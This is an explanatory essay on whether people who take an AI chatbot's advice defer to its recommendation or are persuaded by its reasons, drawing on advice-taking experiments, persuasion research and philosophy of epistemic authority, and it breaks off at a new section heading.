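# Whether people defer to an AI adviser's recommendation or are persuaded by its reasons

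## Recommendations, reasons and how advice-taking is measured

Advice usually consists of a recommendation and reasons for it, and chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT tend to give both. A person who takes the advice may be responding to the recommendation, the reasons, or both. Psychologists and philosophers treat the two responses as different ways of changing one's mind, and the difference affects how far people can safely rely on an AI adviser.

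Suppose two neighbours, Colin and Marta, each have a nine-year-old washing machine that has begun to leak. Each asks a chatbot whether to repair or replace it. The chatbot tells both to replace it because the repair will cost more than half the price of a new machine, a machine that old will probably fail again soon, and a newer one will use less water. Colin has found the chatbot reliable on household matters and orders a new machine without reading past the first line. Marta compares her repair quote with shop prices, sees that the point about cost holds in her case, and orders the same model as Colin, so the shop's records show two identical sales.

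"Replace it" is the *recommendation*, the adviser's verdict on what to do or believe, without support. The *reasons* are the considerations the adviser offers for it. Colin's change of mind is *deference*, which means changing one's view because the adviser endorses an option, and giving that endorsement considerable weight as evidence. Marta's is *persuasion by reasons*, because she changed her view after judging that the adviser's reasons were good.

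Philosophers disagree about how much weight a person must give an adviser's say-so to count as deferring. Some reserve the word for cases where the say-so overrides everything else the person knows. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, require only that it carry considerable evidential weight. This weaker requirement suits the study of advice better because it allows for *partial deference*, where the adviser's say-so is one piece of evidence among several. Their example is a friend who talks someone out of buying a downhill mountain bike for a flat, paved commute. The buyer may change her mind partly because the friend's points about comfort and cost are good and partly because she trusts the friend.

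These definitions can overlap. Marta can check the cost of the repair, but she cannot check whether nine-year-old machines tend to fail again. If she accepts that claim because the chatbot made it, she is deferring about the fact but judging for herself that it bears on her decision. Much ordinary persuasion by reasons probably involves some deference of this kind.

The distinction matters most when the adviser is wrong. Suppose the leak came from a worn door seal that costs a few pounds to replace. Marta would have learned from her quote that the chatbot had the cost wrong, but Colin would still have bought the new machine. Someone who defers completely is right only when the adviser is right. Colin can also explain his choice only by saying who recommended it. When his dishwasher breaks, he will have to ask again, whereas Marta now has a rule of thumb about repair costs and prices.

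Landes and colleagues object to deference most strongly on moral questions, where they think it stunts a person's understanding and growth. They accept that deference is sometimes reasonable, as when people believe physicists about states of matter they have never observed. But they think it is especially out of place with a language model, which produces text by statistical likelihood and has no concern for truth. They argue that a reader who weighs the reasons herself need not care about the model's lack of concern for truth. Both claims seem too strong. A thermometer has no concern for truth either, and people rightly believe its readings because what matters is how often they are right. And a reader can weigh only the considerations she sees, so an adviser that leaves out inconvenient ones or invents a statistic can mislead even a careful reader.

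### The standard experiment

Most of what psychologists know about advice-taking comes from one design, the judge-advisor system. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) credit it to Sniezek and Buckley (1995) in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*. A participant (the "judge") estimates a quantity, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final answer. The adviser can be another person, a group or an algorithm.

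Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, ran a typical version with 30 students and 15 questions about historical dates. In the second round, the computer showed each student the question again, their own first answer, and an estimate drawn at random from those of 50 earlier respondents. Students earned a small bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average. In Yaniv's sample question, which asks when the Suez Canal opened, the student's first answer is 1905 and "advisor K" estimates 1830. The canal opened in 1869, so averaging the two answers would have given a date less than two years off. Averaging often reduces error in this way, so people who ignore a peer's estimate tend to be less accurate.

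The usual measure of influence is the *weight of advice*, the share of the distance from the first answer to the advice that the final answer covers:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If someone first says 100, sees advice of 140 and ends at 120, she has moved 20 of the 40 units, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it. The weight is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, so people who agreed from the start drop out of the analysis. Someone who moves away from the advice, for example from 100 to 90, gets a negative weight. Negative weights were rare with Yaniv's dates, where over 95% of final answers fell between the first answer and the advice, but they become important once an adviser can offer reasons bad enough to repel people.

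Yaniv found that students gave advice a mean weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged below 0.5, although the advisers were about as accurate overall as the students. Bailey and colleagues pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found that people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

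The advice in these experiments is a number given without reasons, so people's movement towards it looks like deference, usually partial. But deference may not explain all of it. In another of his studies, Yaniv generated the advice by adding a fixed number of years to each student's own answer or subtracting it, and students gave more weight to advice that happened to point towards the truth. He suggests that they found more support for it in memory. If so, a recommendation given without reasons can prompt people to look for their own.

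Yaniv argues that the weights are low because people can inspect the thinking behind their own answer but not behind the adviser's. An adviser who gives reasons should therefore carry more weight. However, in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) found no such increase for moral advice.

When advice comes with reasons, the weight of advice no longer shows whether people changed their estimates because of the recommendation or the reasons. Suppose two managers each estimate that translating a manual will take 100 hours. An AI system estimates 140, giving as its reason that they left out 40 hours of proofreading. One manager considers the system about as good a judge as herself, so she splits the difference and says 120. The other agrees that he forgot the proofreading but knows that his proofreader will need only 20 hours,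 so he also says 120. Both have a weight of advice of 0.5. If the system had given only its figure, she would still have moved to 120, but he would have stayed at 100.

An average weight can also hide differences in how people respond to advice. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, model advice-taking as a choice among the three responses in their title. A mean weight of 0.3 could come from ten people who each moved 30% of the way toward the advice, or from seven who ignored it and three who adopted it fully. The measure also requires numerical answers. Yaniv notes that verbal advice does not lend itself to this kind of weighting, and much of the advice people seek from chatbots is verbal. For verbal advice, experimenters use cruder measures, such as how far a participant moves a slider between two options, or what share of participants pick the option the chatbot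 endorsed.

### Two routes to persuasion

Social psychologists drew a similar distinction well before chatbots. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, describe two routes by which a message can change an attitude. A person on the central route thinks carefully about the merits of the arguments, while a person on the peripheral route relies on a cue, such as the speaker's expertise or good looks, without examining the arguments. The central route dominates when the person has both the motivation and the ability to think the matter through. Petty and Cacioppo hold that attitudes formed this way last longer, predict behaviour better and stand up better to counter-argument. They also accept that careful thought can lead to a wrong answer, since people can scrutinise a message with a bias towards the conclusion they want.

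Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, had already tested the idea on 145 students at the University of Missouri. The students heard a recorded proposal to make final-year students pass a comprehensive exam to graduate. Half believed it might take effect the following year, and half believed it would take effect in ten years, too late to affect them. The recording gave either eight strong arguments or eight weak ones, and the experimenters attributed it either to a class at a local high school or to the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, led by a Princeton professor.

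The source hardly mattered to students who might have to sit the exam. Strong arguments produced standardised attitude scores of 0.64 when attributed to the expert commission and 0.61 when attributed to the school class, and weak arguments produced −0.38 and −0.58. Among students whom the exam could not affect, attributing the arguments to the commission instead of the class raised scores from −0.12 to 0.40 for strong arguments and from −0.64 to 0.25 for weak ones. Argument quality still seems to have had some effect in this group when the school class was the source, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

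Deference resembles the peripheral route and persuasion by reasons the central one, a parallel Landes and colleagues also draw. The parallel is loose because peripheral cues also include pleasant music and free food, which can influence people without being treated as evidence, as an adviser's recommendation is. Deference can also take thought, as when someone studies an adviser's track record, though Petty and Cacioppo would still call that peripheral because none of the thinking concerns the merits of the issue. Under their model, people who care about getting the answer right but lack the knowledge to judge the arguments fall back on cues. Users would therefore defer to an AI adviser most on the subjects they know least about, which are often the subjects they seek advice on.

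Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) reject the division in *Persuasion by a Single Route*. They argue that "an expert says so" and "scores rose where other universities tried it" are both evidence from which a person draws a conclusion, and that the mind handles them in the same way. They may be right about the psychology, but Colin's new belief would still depend on the chatbot's reliability in a way that Marta's does not, which matters if the chatbot is wrong.

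People can treat the presence of reasons as a cue that a recommendation is sound, without weighing the reasons themselves. Petty and Cacioppo imagine a cigarette advertisement that lists twenty reasons why the brand is best. An older smoker who worries about tar may read the list and weigh it, while a teenage non-smoker may think better of the brand merely because there seem to be so many points in its favour. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) suggests that people learn a rule that length implies strength, and cites an experiment in which participants who seemed to be following such simple rules agreed more with nine arguments than with three. For this reason, Petty and colleagues used eight arguments in both versions of their recording. Similarly, a user who sees three points under a chatbot's recommendation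 and assumes, without weighing them, that the recommendation was well thought out is still deferring.

### Four cells and three levers

To separate the two processes, experimenters have to vary what the adviser supplies. A recommendation can be present or absent, and so can reasons, which gives four possible cells:

| | Reasons present | Reasons absent |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation present | "Replace it", with the points about cost, age and water | "Replace it" |
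| Recommendation absent | The points about cost, age and water, with no verdict | No advice |

Comparing a bare recommendation with no advice measures the effect of the recommendation alone. Comparing full advice with the bare recommendation measures what the reasons add. Experimenters make this second comparison most readily, but it can mislead. Suppose that a bare recommendation shifts opinion by ten points, that reasons alone also shift it by ten, and that the two together still shift it by ten, because either is enough to move everyone who can be moved. Removing the reasons from the full advice would then change nothing, even though some readers had weighed them and found them good. Only a condition with reasons and no recommendation would show that the reasons can shift opinion by themselves. That condition is hard to create, because a reader given three points in favour of a new machine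 can infer that the adviser recommends it.

Experimenters use one of three methods. One is to remove the reasons. Krügel and colleagues took ChatGPT's replies to a moral dilemma, kept the sentence of advice word for word and deleted the argument around it. Deleting the argument also shortens the text, and length alone can influence readers, so Landes and colleagues replaced the argument with a neutral restatement of the problem.

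Another method is to make the reasons worse while keeping the recommendation the same. If people follow the advice just as often, they are probably deferring. If they stop, they have at least read the reasons, but this doesn't show that good reasons would have persuaded them. They may have been ready to defer until they read an absurd reason, which can act as a *defeater*, something that cancels the support a recommendation would otherwise give.

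The remaining method is to vary the source by giving readers the same text under different names or after different experiences of the adviser's quality. If the advice influences readers less when it comes from a poorer source, they were deferring to the source. If it influences them just as much, the reasons may have persuaded them, but Landes and colleagues point out that readers may also ignore the adviser's reputation and still defer, one answer at a time, to any advice that looks good enough.

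## When a verdict is enough and when reasons should add something

Ignoring an adviser's reasons is sometimes sensible. Most people who take an antibiotic cannot judge the medical reasons for it, and a patient who overruled her doctor whenever the explanation seemed weak would probably stay ill longer. Philosophers disagree about how much an expert's verdict should replace a person's own thinking, and about whether moral questions are an exception. Their positions lead to different predictions about what people will do when an adviser gives no reasons or bad ones.

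### Verdicts that replace one's own reasons

A bold defence of deference comes from the philosophy of law. Joseph Raz imagined two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator, whose job is to weigh the reasons on each side. If the loser then weighs the decision alongside his original reasons, he counts those reasons twice and defeats the purpose of having an arbitrator. Raz wrote that the decision is "meant to replace the reasons on which it depends" (quoted in Himma, *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*), and he called this replacement *preemption*.

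Only some people who issue instructions earn this treatment. Under Raz's usual test, a person has authority over someone else if following that person's directives would bring the other's actions more in line with the reasons that apply to him than working from those reasons himself. *Can Raz's Pre-Emption Thesis Survive under a Dworkinian Theory of Law* (2021) quotes this test from Raz's book *The Morality of Freedom*.

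Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's idea from action to belief. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (Jäger, 2016) summarises her thesis before arguing against it. Zagzebski holds that someone who learns that an authority believes a claim should believe it too, and should replace all her earlier reasons bearing on it with the single reason that the authority believes it. Suppose a patient thinks her rash is an allergy because it appeared after she changed her soap, and a dermatologist tells her it is fungal. On Zagzebski's view, the patient should believe the dermatologist and stop counting the soap as evidence.

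Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, explain why the patient should no longer rely on the soap as evidence. She learns from the dermatologist's verdict that the rash is probably fungal and that someone better at judging such evidence has already judged hers. She therefore has reason to distrust her own reading of it. Philosophers call such a reason an *undercutting* defeater, because it removes the support that evidence gave to a belief without showing that the belief is false.

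The explanation holds only if the authority has considered the layperson's evidence. If the patient never mentioned the soap, the dermatologist's verdict doesn't reflect it, and the patient has no reason to set that evidence aside. This is a serious limit for AI advice, since a chatbot usually has no information about a user's situation beyond what the user has typed.

Critics such as Jennifer Lackey reject preemption altogether. On their *total evidence* view, an expert's word is one more piece of evidence, often a weighty one, to be added to whatever else a person knows. Lackey's main objection is that people who have set aside all their own reasons can't notice when an expert says something monstrous. Grundmann (2021), in *Preemptive Authority*, replies that outrageousness alone is a poor ground for rejecting an expert, because some outrageous expert judgements are true. He argues that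 preemption still allows laypeople to reject some of the false ones, for example by checking whether other experts agree, which doesn't require them to have their own view on the subject.

Preemption can give a layperson the right choice with slightly wrong confidence. Suppose an expert is right 80% of the time on some kind of yes-or-no question, a layperson is right 60% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. When they agree, the chance that they are right is 86%. When they disagree, the chance that the expert is right is 73%. The layperson should follow the expert either way, but preemption would leave her 80% confident in both cases. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz also argue formally, in *Yet Another Argument Against Preemption*, that preemption is false given reasonable assumptions about reliability.

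Jäger points out that replacing one's own evidence with an expert's word causes the most trouble when the two agree. A layperson who is already 90% sure of something, on good independent grounds, would have to drop to 80% on hearing that an 80% reliable expert agrees with her, which can't be right. Still, her own evidence should change her choice only when it outweighs the expert's word, as it might if a repair shop has just shown her that the leak comes from a worn seal.

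### Counting a reason once

The same worry about counting twice applies to reasons the adviser gives. Suppose someone thinks replacing and repairing her washing machine are equally likely to be the better choice, so her odds are 1 to 1. Her adviser picks the better option 80% of the time, so it recommends replacement in 80% of the cases where replacement is better and in 20% of the cases where repair is better. Hearing "replace it" multiplies her odds by 80/20, or 4, which makes them 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

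Now the adviser adds an argument that would double her odds if she heard it alone. If the argument is independent of the recommendation, her odds rise to 8 to 1, or 89%. Independence here means that if she already knew which option was better, learning the recommendation wouldn't help her predict whether she would get this argument. That might be roughly true if one adviser made the recommendation and another, working separately, gave the argument.

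Usually, however, an adviser recommends replacement partly because of the argument it then gives. The recommendation's multiplier of 4 already includes some of the argument's force, and doubling the odds again would count that force twice. If the recommendation reflects all of it, her belief should stay at 80%, and the recommendation *screens off* the argument:

P(replacement is better | recommendation and argument) = P(replacement is better | recommendation)

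When the recommendation reflects only part of the argument's strength, the answer is between 80% and 89%. Someone who hears a good argument and doesn't change their mind may therefore be reasoning well.

Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, examines a version of this problem that arises within one person's reasoning. He illustrates screening off with a detective who finds a suspect's fingerprints at a crime scene. The prints are evidence of guilt because they suggest that the suspect was there, so they add nothing if the detective already knows that the suspect was there at the time of the crime. Weatherson then considers a rational person who has judged, from some evidence, that a claim is true. Her judgement would be evidence for anyone else who trusted her. But if she counts both the judgement and the evidence behind it, she seems to count the same evidence twice. One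 solution is that her judgement screens off her evidence, so that only the judgement counts from then on.

Weatherson thinks this solution is wrong, partly because it leads to a regress. If a judgement replaces the evidence behind it, a second judgement based on the first should replace the first, and so on until the person has no evidence left. He also describes a doctor, Helen, who has been on duty for 12 hours. Doctors at that stage tend to be too cautious, and Helen has no prior reason to think she is an exception. She concludes that a patient probably needs a certain drug but that she should run tests first, because the symptoms also fit conditions in which the drug would do harm. If her judgement had replaced the medical evidence, she should correct it for the usual excess of caution and prescribe at once. Weatherson calls that a horrible breach of good practice and concludes that the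 symptoms still count as evidence.

The example is less decisive than the regress argument. Helen could become more confident that the drug is right and still order the tests, because a mistake would hurt the patient badly. Weatherson himself makes this point about a similar case, warning against inferring a doctor's beliefs directly from what she ought to do.

Whether an adviser's reasons make the verdict redundant, or the reverse, depends on whether the adviser or the person being advised can judge the reasons better. A mathematician who follows every step of a proof learns nothing more about the theorem from hearing that its author believes it. A patient who can't read a scan learns nothing from seeing it, so he has to rely on the doctor's verdict. Most users of AI advice fall somewhere in between, because they can tell good arguments from bad ones, but not reliably.

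Suppose such a user finds the adviser's argument convincing in 90% of the cases where the recommendation is right and in 60% of the cases where it is wrong, because a fluent adviser can make a fair case for a bad option. The recommendation alone has made her 80% confident that it is right. A convincing argument multiplies her odds by 90/60, which raises her confidence to 86%. An unconvincing one multiplies them by 10/40, which lowers it to 50%. She expected a usually good adviser to convince her, so a convincing argument changes her confidence much less than a poor one does.

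A rational reader who weighs every argument can therefore seem to ignore good reasons and notice only bad ones. Landes and colleagues found roughly this pattern with moral advice and interpreted it as deference. The calculation suggests that the pattern alone can't show whether people deferred or weighed the reasons.

The calculation also shows when reasons are worthless as evidence. If the adviser can write an argument that convinces her in 90% of cases whether or not its recommendation is right, a convincing argument leaves her confidence in it at 80%. She would do just as well to read only the first line, as Colin did.

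### How a weak reason can lower belief

In that example, a poor argument cancels the effect of the recommendation, so the user's opinion ends up unchanged. Weak arguments can even leave people less convinced than if they had heard nothing. This seems irrational, since even a weak argument gives some support.

In *Damned by Faint Praise*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) explain the effect by what the speaker left out. They gave 95 Cardiff University students the university application of a fictional pupil, James, who wanted to study mathematics. The students rated from 0 to 100 whether the university should accept him, read a reference, and rated him again. One group read a reference from his maths teacher that said only that James was punctual and tried to look smart. A second group read the same remark from a personal tutor who met him once a term. A third group read the teacher's detailed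 praise of James's mathematical ability, followed by the remark about punctuality.

The remark alone lowered ratings when it came from the teacher and had no reliable effect when it came from the tutor. When it followed the teacher's praise, it raised ratings. A maths teacher would know whether James was good at maths and would presumably mention it if he were, so the teacher's silence counts against him. The tutor's silence may only mean that the tutor doesn't know.

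Silence should lower belief in a claim when it is less likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose teachers fail to mention mathematical ability in 10% of references for strong mathematicians and in 60% of references for weak ones. The omission then divides the odds that James is strong by six, and praise for his punctuality is too weak to offset that. Harris and colleagues asked the students for their own estimates of these figures. Among those who read only the weak remark, just four gave estimates under which silence should not have counted against James, and none of the four showed the effect.

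If this explanation is right, weak evidence should backfire only for people who expect the speaker to show the best evidence available. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested this with a game. Two contestants can see five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, and a judge can't. One contestant wins if the judge decides that the sticks average more than five inches, and the other wins if the judge decides they average less. Each may reveal one stick. Suppose the contestant who wants a high average reveals a six-inch stick. If that is the longest stick, and the four hidden sticks are equally likely to be any length from one inch to six, all five average about four inches, even though a six-inch stick on its own looks like mild evidence for a high average.

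Barnett and colleagues asked 723 participants which stick from an example set a contestant would show, then had them act as the judge. Two-thirds expected contestants to show their strongest stick. When these participants saw weak evidence, their average belief in the contestant's side fell to about 35 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The remaining third stayed at 50. Participants' own answers determined their group, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they thought about the game. Still, the result is hard to explain unless some participants reasoned about the contestant's motives.

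Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman found a similar effect in cases with no obvious advocate. In one experiment, described by Brown University (2011), people could take a certain $10 or a bet that paid $30 if the Republicans won the House of Representatives in 2010. Some first read that a newspaper had endorsed a Republican in a close race. They were less willing to bet on the party than people who had read nothing, even though other people rated the weak evidence in these studies as positive when they saw it on its own.

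The researchers' explanation is that people who read about one cause think about it and neglect the others, which doesn't involve missing arguments. Those who read nothing supply their own reasons for expecting a Republican win, and these are probably better than a single endorsement. Both explanations may be correct, and Barnett and colleagues accept that the social and non-social mechanisms can operate together. If an AI adviser gives a weak reason, a user might assume the chatbot had no better one, or might focus on that reason and forget her own better reasons for the same choice.

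An absurd reason, unlike a weak one, is mainly evidence that the chatbot has malfunctioned. If a chatbot recommends a new washing machine because the old one is unhappy, the recommendation should multiply the user's odds in favour of replacement by about 1 instead of 4, which leaves her with her starting view. She should move past that view, towards repair, only if she infers something more, such as that no good reason for replacement exists. Evidence of a malfunction is a defeater, which alone explains why people stop following advice but not why they would move in the opposite direction.

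### Understanding and moral deference

People often want more from advice than the right answer. The philosopher Alison Hills argues that deference can pass on knowledge but not understanding, which people have to form for themselves. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) applies her argument to AI systems that give moral advice. A historian can tell a student every major event in the decline of the Byzantine Empire, but the student understands why Constantinople fell only when she sees how the events fit together. Similarly, someone can learn from an authority that he shouldn't steal from a friend, but if he doesn't understand why, he will be poorly prepared for the next case involving theft and unable to justify himself to others.

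Many people find it odd to believe that eating meat is wrong solely because a priest or an ethics professor said so. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai report several explanations besides Hills's. Crisp and Howell hold that virtue requires acting for the right reasons and takes practice, and that deference replaces this practice. Fileva argues that people owe it to their community to use their own moral judgement. A community corrects its authorities only if its members question them, so people who always defer free-ride on the members who question.

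Defenders of moral deference answer that moral mistakes harm other people. David Enoch argues that if someone else is more likely to be right about whether an act would wrong a third person, refusing to defer puts the third person at needless risk for the sake of one's own moral development. Weatherson discusses a medical parallel from David Christensen, in which a resident awake for 36 hours must prescribe for a critically ill patient. Christensen thinks she should doubt her own conclusion and get a colleague to check it. Weatherson denies that she must doubt it, but agrees she shouldn't act on it alone.

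Weatherson also treats moral testimony as ordinary evidence. He imagines Frances, who correctly believes that one may lie to prevent a grave wrong, until brilliant professors give her strong arguments that lying is always wrong. A man with an axe then comes to her door looking for her flatmate. Weatherson thinks Frances should believe her professors, because she has excellent evidence from experts, but should lie anyway. Someone who accepts this can treat moral testimony as good evidence without letting it settle what to do.

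For AI advice, the defence works only if the adviser is more reliable than the user and the user has some way to know it. This is harder to establish for moral questions than for medical ones, where people can eventually see whether patients recover. Giubilini and Savulescu (2018) avoid part of the difficulty in *The artificial moral advisor* by proposing a system that works from the user's own principles and values. They argue that it would enhance the user's autonomy and correct for bias. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai object that such a system helps only people whose values are already sound, and that users may feel their moral work is done once they have entered their values.

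Enoch and Hills are partly addressing different questions. Someone who must decide tonight whether to report a colleague has good reason to rely on a better judge, but if she will face such decisions throughout her career, she also has good reason to learn how to make them. An adviser who gives reasons can help her do both, provided that she reads them.

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai give a fuller argument that people can learn from an AI that has no concern for truth. They contrast being told that it is raining, which requires relying on the speaker, with being shown the rain through a window. A speaker can show someone something without being sincere. In their example, a biologist named Sonja has a colleague, Rahij, who always greets her with the joke that she has messed up the statistics in her new paper. One day the joke makes her think back over her analysis, and she spots a real mistake.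 Rahij knew nothing about it, but Sonja's knowledge is secure because she can see the error for herself. A chatbot's reason could prompt a user in the same way.

The argument works only for claims the user can check, as Sonja could with her data. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai also concede that the source matters even when checking is possible. In another version of the story, Sonja laughs off Rahij's joke but goes back to her analysis when a colleague trained in statistics asks the same question. People can't check everything, and they decide what to check partly by who raised it, so even the most independent weighing of reasons depends on some prior trust.

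### What each account predicts

These arguments suggest three ways people might respond to a recommendation that comes with reasons. In *pure deference*, they follow the recommendation whatever the reasons say. In *conditional deference*, they follow it unless they find something in the reasons that counts against following it. In *persuasion by reasons*, they respond to the reasons and give the recommendation no weight. People will often mix these responses, but the extremes lead to different predictions.

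| | Pure deference | Conditional deference | Persuasion by reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons removed | Advice has the same influence | Advice has the same influence | Influence disappears, unless people supply the reasons themselves |
| Reasons made worse | Advice has the same influence | Influence holds until a flaw is obvious, then collapses | Influence falls as the reasons get weaker |
| Reasons favour the other option | People follow the recommendation | People who notice the conflict discount the advice | People follow the reasons |
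| New case later, without advice | No better than people who had no advice | No better than people who had no advice | People apply the reasons where they fit |

Removing the reasons can't distinguish pure from conditional deference. Making them absurd can, but agreement would also collapse among people persuaded by reasons, so replacing good reasons with mediocre ones is more informative. A test on a new case works best when the old reason now supports the opposite choice. Suppose Colin and Marta each have a dishwasher break down a year later, and repair would cost a tenth of the price of a new one. Marta's rule about costs favours repair, but Colin may remember only that the chatbot told him to replace an old appliance.

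When removing the reasons from advice changes nothing, as Krügel and colleagues found, the result fits deference, but it also fits several other explanations. For example, people may already have known the reasons. Most owners of a nine-year-old washing machine know that old machines break down, so hearing it from a chatbot gives them nothing new to weigh. Landes and colleagues checked for this by asking participants whether the advice had raised considerations they had not thought of, though people may misremember what they had in mind a minute earlier.

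People may also work out the reasons themselves once they see the recommendation. Someone who reads only "replace it" can think of the cost and the water bill on her own. She would then have weighed the same considerations as someone who read them, and the experiment would show no difference. Fernbach and colleagues' work suggests that people do fill such gaps, sometimes with better reasons than an experimenter would have given them. This is less likely with unfamiliar subjects, so a fair test needs reasons that participants don't already know and can't easily guess.

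Finally, the study may be too small. Landes and colleagues chose their sample to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. If the true difference were a tenth of a standard deviation, a study of that size would detect it only about one time in five. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly six times as many people. We should also expect small differences if people weigh reasons sensibly, since a good argument from an adviser they already trust should move them only a little further.

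## Experiments that remove the reasons

The most direct test of whether people need an adviser's reasons is to remove them and keep the recommendation. Researchers have tried this with moral, financial and factual advice. In some experiments people followed the bare recommendation about as readily as the full advice, and in others the advice had more influence when it included reasons.

### A dilemma with the argument deleted

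In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a footbridge onto the track, which will kill him. Krügel and colleagues gave participants one piece of advice about this dilemma and then asked whether pushing the stranger would be right.

The advice in the experiment came from replies that ChatGPT had given in December 2022. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) had already found, in *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, that the chatbot's moral advice was highly inconsistent, so the experiment could use real replies on both sides of the question.

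The experiment independently varied whether the advice was for or against pushing, whether it included ChatGPT's argument or only the recommendation, and whether the researchers credited it to ChatGPT or to a human moral adviser. The analysis covered 1,269 people across the eight resulting groups.

Among people who received ChatGPT's advice with an argument, 70% approved of pushing if the advice favoured it and 27% if the advice opposed it, a gap of 43 percentage points. Among those who received one sentence of advice without an argument, the figures were 77% and 23%, a gap of 54 points. If the arguments had persuaded people, the gap should have been wider with them than without them.

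Chance could account for some of the difference between the two gaps. Each of the four ChatGPT groups had roughly 160 people, so that difference has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The 95% interval runs from a gap 24 points narrower with arguments to one 2 points wider, which, taken at face value, rules out any benefit from the arguments above about two points. That limit is so low only because the observed gap was narrower with arguments. If the two gaps had been equal, a benefit of up to 13 points would still have been possible. It seems safe to say that the arguments didn't help much, but not that they did harm.

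About half the participants read advice credited to the human adviser, and they were no more likely to follow it when it came with an argument. So the result can't be explained by people ignoring moral arguments only when they come from machines.

Krügel and colleagues suggest that people follow the advice because it offers an easy way out of the dilemma. Both options are bad, and a recommendation lets people stop deliberating and find a justification afterwards. This would be neither persuasion by reasons nor deference as defined here, because someone who wants a way out need not treat the recommendation as evidence about what is right, and might follow a coin toss just as readily. The experiment had no group advised by a coin toss, so it can't distinguish this explanation from ordinary deference. It also had no group without advice, so the 54 points could reflect movement in both directions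 or mostly in one.

The study has other limits. It used a single dilemma that many people have met before. The arguments came from a chatbot that had just been released, and current models can probably write better ones. The researchers also excluded people who failed comprehension checks, which should have made an effect of arguments easier to find by removing careless readers who missed them. The exclusions could have biased the comparison if the longer text had caused more people to fail, but there is no sign of this in the ChatGPT groups, which ended up with 332 people who read an argument and 315 who didn't.

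Krügel and colleagues published the final version in the journal *AI and Ethics* in 2026 as *Justification optional*. They replaced the preprint title's claim that ChatGPT's advice "drives" moral judgements with the claim that it "can still influence" them, which is more cautious and suits an experiment with one dilemma.

### Two opposite portfolios

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) recruited 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 who bear the investment risk of their workplace pensions. Each participant divided a hypothetical pension among eleven products, using a table of past returns and risk grades. They then saw a portfolio recommended by an AI system and could revise their own. A bonus of up to 30,000 won depended on how the final portfolio performed in a simulation.

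Participants were randomly given one of two recommendations. GPT-4 Turbo produced an aggressive portfolio, with 30% in a single very-high-risk product. GPT-4o, given the same table, produced a conservative one, with 40% in two low-risk products. Participants knew that the advice came from an AI system but not which model had written it. Half of each group also read a short rationale.

The researchers measured influence by *pass-through*, the share of the difference between two recommendations that appears in people's final choices. Suppose an adviser tells one group to put 20% of its savings in shares and another to put in 60%. If the first group invests an average of 35% and the second 50%, a 40-point difference in advice has produced a 15-point difference in behaviour, so pass-through is 15/40, or about 0.38.

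With eleven products, the calculation needs one more step. Choi and colleagues drew a line from the conservative portfolio, at position 0, to the aggressive one, at position 1. They found the point on this line that corresponded to each participant's portfolio and ignored any differences in other directions. Then:

pass-through = average final position after aggressive advice − average final position after conservative advice

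The main estimate, which also adjusts for where people started, was 0.37, with a 95% interval of 0.30 to 0.43. The choice of model therefore affected how much risk participants took. Those who received the aggressive advice ended with about 8 percentage points more of their pension in very-high-risk products than those who received the conservative advice. The researchers detected no difference in expected return relative to risk.

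Pass-through has an advantage over the weight of advice, which attributes any movement toward the recommendation to the adviser, including changes people would have made on a second look. In this experiment, portfolios moved closer to the recommendation participants received, but also slightly closer to the one they never saw, because the two often lay in similar directions from people's first choices. Pass-through removes that shared movement by comparing randomly assigned groups.

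Most participants compromised between their original portfolio and the recommended one. After seeing the recommendation, 81% revised their portfolios, and 95% of those who revised moved towards it, covering about half the distance on average. This looks like partial deference. It doesn't fit very well with the idea that people defer to avoid making a decision, because they could have done that by copying the recommended column.

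The rationale had no detectable effect, but the experiment doesn't rule out a large one. Pass-through was 0.32 without a rationale and 0.41 with one, a difference of 0.09. The standard errors that Choi and colleagues report imply a 95% interval of about −0.04 to 0.22 for this difference. At the upper end, a one-paragraph rationale would have increased the influence of the advice by two-thirds. The observed difference could easily have been statistically significant in a larger study.

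The rationales were also poorly suited to a test of persuasion. Each was a short, general paragraph that appealed to diversification and the balance between stability and return. Both portfolios came with this kind of argument, although one was much riskier. A reader who would find such a paragraph equally convincing for either portfolio learns nothing from it about which to choose.

A more specific reason might have worked better. After the task, 27% of participants said their original portfolio had offered a higher return than the recommended one at lower risk, but this was true for only 3%. People who held this belief wrongly moved less towards the recommendation, though some may have adopted the belief afterwards to justify how little they had moved. Figures for the return and risk of both portfolios would have shown these people their mistake. The rationale couldn't do this because its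 text depended only on the recommendation, not on the portfolio the person had originally chosen.

### Experiments where reasons added weight

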